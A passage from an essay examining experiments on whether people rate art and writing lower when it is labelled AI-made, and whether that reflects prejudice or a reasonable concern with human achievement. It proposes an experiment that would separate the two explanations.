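| Meaning, including skill and creativity | 26 | Moderate, negative |

The effect varied a great deal between studies. Dolan (2026) reported in *Bias against AI art is so deep* that it was weaker among younger people and stronger online than in laboratories and galleries. The experiments appeared between January 2017 and September 2024, so many involved generators that now look primitive. De Rooij told Dolan that many of the experiments presented AI as an independent artist, which isn't how artists normally use it. That may have provoked a stronger reaction than a gallery label saying that a photographer had worked with Midjourney would.

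The largest set of experiments concerned writing. For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. They asked readers to evaluate poems and stories written with ChatGPT, and told some of them that a human was the author. Mentioning AI lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. The drop was small but persistent. Readers also gave lower ratings to work they thought a person had written with AI's help.

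Labels can also mislead people about human work. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) tested 556 people on passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. The labels biased people by 13.7 percentage points in favour of whatever they thought was human. Thirteen AI models showed a bias of 34.3 points on the same task.

### Achievement or prejudice

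A viewer who thinks less of a picture after reading "AI" on the label may be responding to a fact about how it was made, like Dutton's listener who learns that a piano recording was sped up. If the viewer thought a grieving painter was telling them something, they may be right to feel differently when they learn that nobody was telling them anything.

Alternatively, the label may trigger a prejudice that could fade as people get used to the technology. De Rooij thought resistance to AI art might be temporary, like the early hostility to photography.

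The meta-analysis partly supports both sides. AI labels had their largest effect on judgements of meaning, skill and creativity, where a work's origin is obviously relevant. This fits the idea that viewers respond to what someone did or meant. But labels also had a small effect on how people perceived colour and shape. The effort behind a picture doesn't change how vivid its red is, so this effect looks more like a dislike of AI spreading to everything about the picture. However, only six studies measured perception of colour and shape.

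The age difference is weaker evidence of fading than it seems. Young people may stay tolerant as they age, or they may come to care more about who made things. Surveying people of different ages at about the same time cannot show which will happen.

Some people's reactions to an AI label depend on what they believe about creativity. In one of the four experiments in *Defending humankind* (2023), participants felt less awe at a painting labelled as AI-made, although all the paintings were AI-generated. The whole difference came from people who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*. A critic of Leo could call that belief a prejudice, but if it is true, these people were responding sensibly to the label. The experiment cannot settle whether the belief is true.

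Haverals found that AI models are biased towards human work, which shows that a system can favour such work without ever encountering an author through it. He suggests that the models absorbed this attitude from human culture during training. People could also pick it up from their surroundings, though those who first held it may have had good reasons.

### An experiment that could separate them

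Most label experiments change two things at once. The word "AI" tells people which tool someone used, and it also suggests that nobody did much or meant much. A better experiment would vary these separately. Suppose that researchers show everyone the same picture of a drowned village, but give each of four groups a different account of how an illustrator made it. The two explanations predict different ratings:

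| What viewers hear | If achievement and communication matter | If viewers are prejudiced against AI |
|---|---|---|
| She painted her grandfather's village over six weeks | High | High |
| She spent six weeks on it with an image generator, rejecting and repainting versions | High | Low |
| She quickly traced a stranger's postcard by hand | Low | High |
| She typed one line and kept the first result | Low | Low |

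The middle two rows matter most. The researchers would have to describe her decisions carefully, because someone could reasonably think that six weeks with a generator takes less skill than six weeks with a brush. They could also ask how bright the water looks, which her effort should not affect. Real viewers would probably show some of both patterns, and the experiment could measure how much of each.

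Repeating the experiment over ten years would test whether the reaction fades. If the reaction comes only from unfamiliarity, ratings of both AI versions should rise as people get used to the tools. If people care about achievement, the picture made from a one-line prompt should still rate poorly. But a fading reaction would not prove that it had been a prejudice, because people can also stop caring about something that matters.

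Raj, Berg and Seamans came fairly close. They tried presenting the writing as a collaboration and making the AI seem more human, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. This is some evidence that the penalty comes from prejudice, although the word "collaboration" can leave readers unsure how much the person contributed.

Other results in the paper's *Online Appendix* point the other way. In an experiment with 2,753 people, the researchers also asked how much effort had gone into each story. When they controlled for the answers, the AI label no longer lowered ratings. In another experiment, the label lowered ratings of creativity and enjoyment less when the characters were aliens than when they were humans. That would make sense if readers want stories about human life from someone who has lived one, since human authors have no experience of being aliens either. But the label's effect was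 not smaller for animal characters. The result about effort is also hard to interpret, because readers estimated the effort after seeing the label, and someone who dislikes AI may rate a story lower on every question.

*Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a 2025 review, still listed as open questions whether people would think better of AI art after seeing it made or learning how much time and effort it took.

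### Caring about origin and differing in kind

Even a perfect version of this experiment could not prove Leo right. It might show that people value a picture more when someone struggled over it and meant something by it, and that they keep doing so for decades. But people can have good reasons to care about an object's history without that history changing what kind of thing it is. A collector will pay far more for a guitar because a famous musician owned it, though it is the same kind of thing as the next guitar off the production line.

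If viewers did not care whether a work was art or machine output, that would not prove Leo wrong either. He thinks the difference exists whether or not people care about it, just as a fossil differs from a plaster cast in having come from an animal, even if museum visitors enjoy both equally.

If art is a matter of convention, viewers' attitudes are more relevant to Leo's claim, because what people agree to call art helps decide what is art. But these experiments mostly asked people how much they liked a work, or how creative or meaningful they found it. Someone could love a generated image and still agree with Leo that it differs in kind from art.
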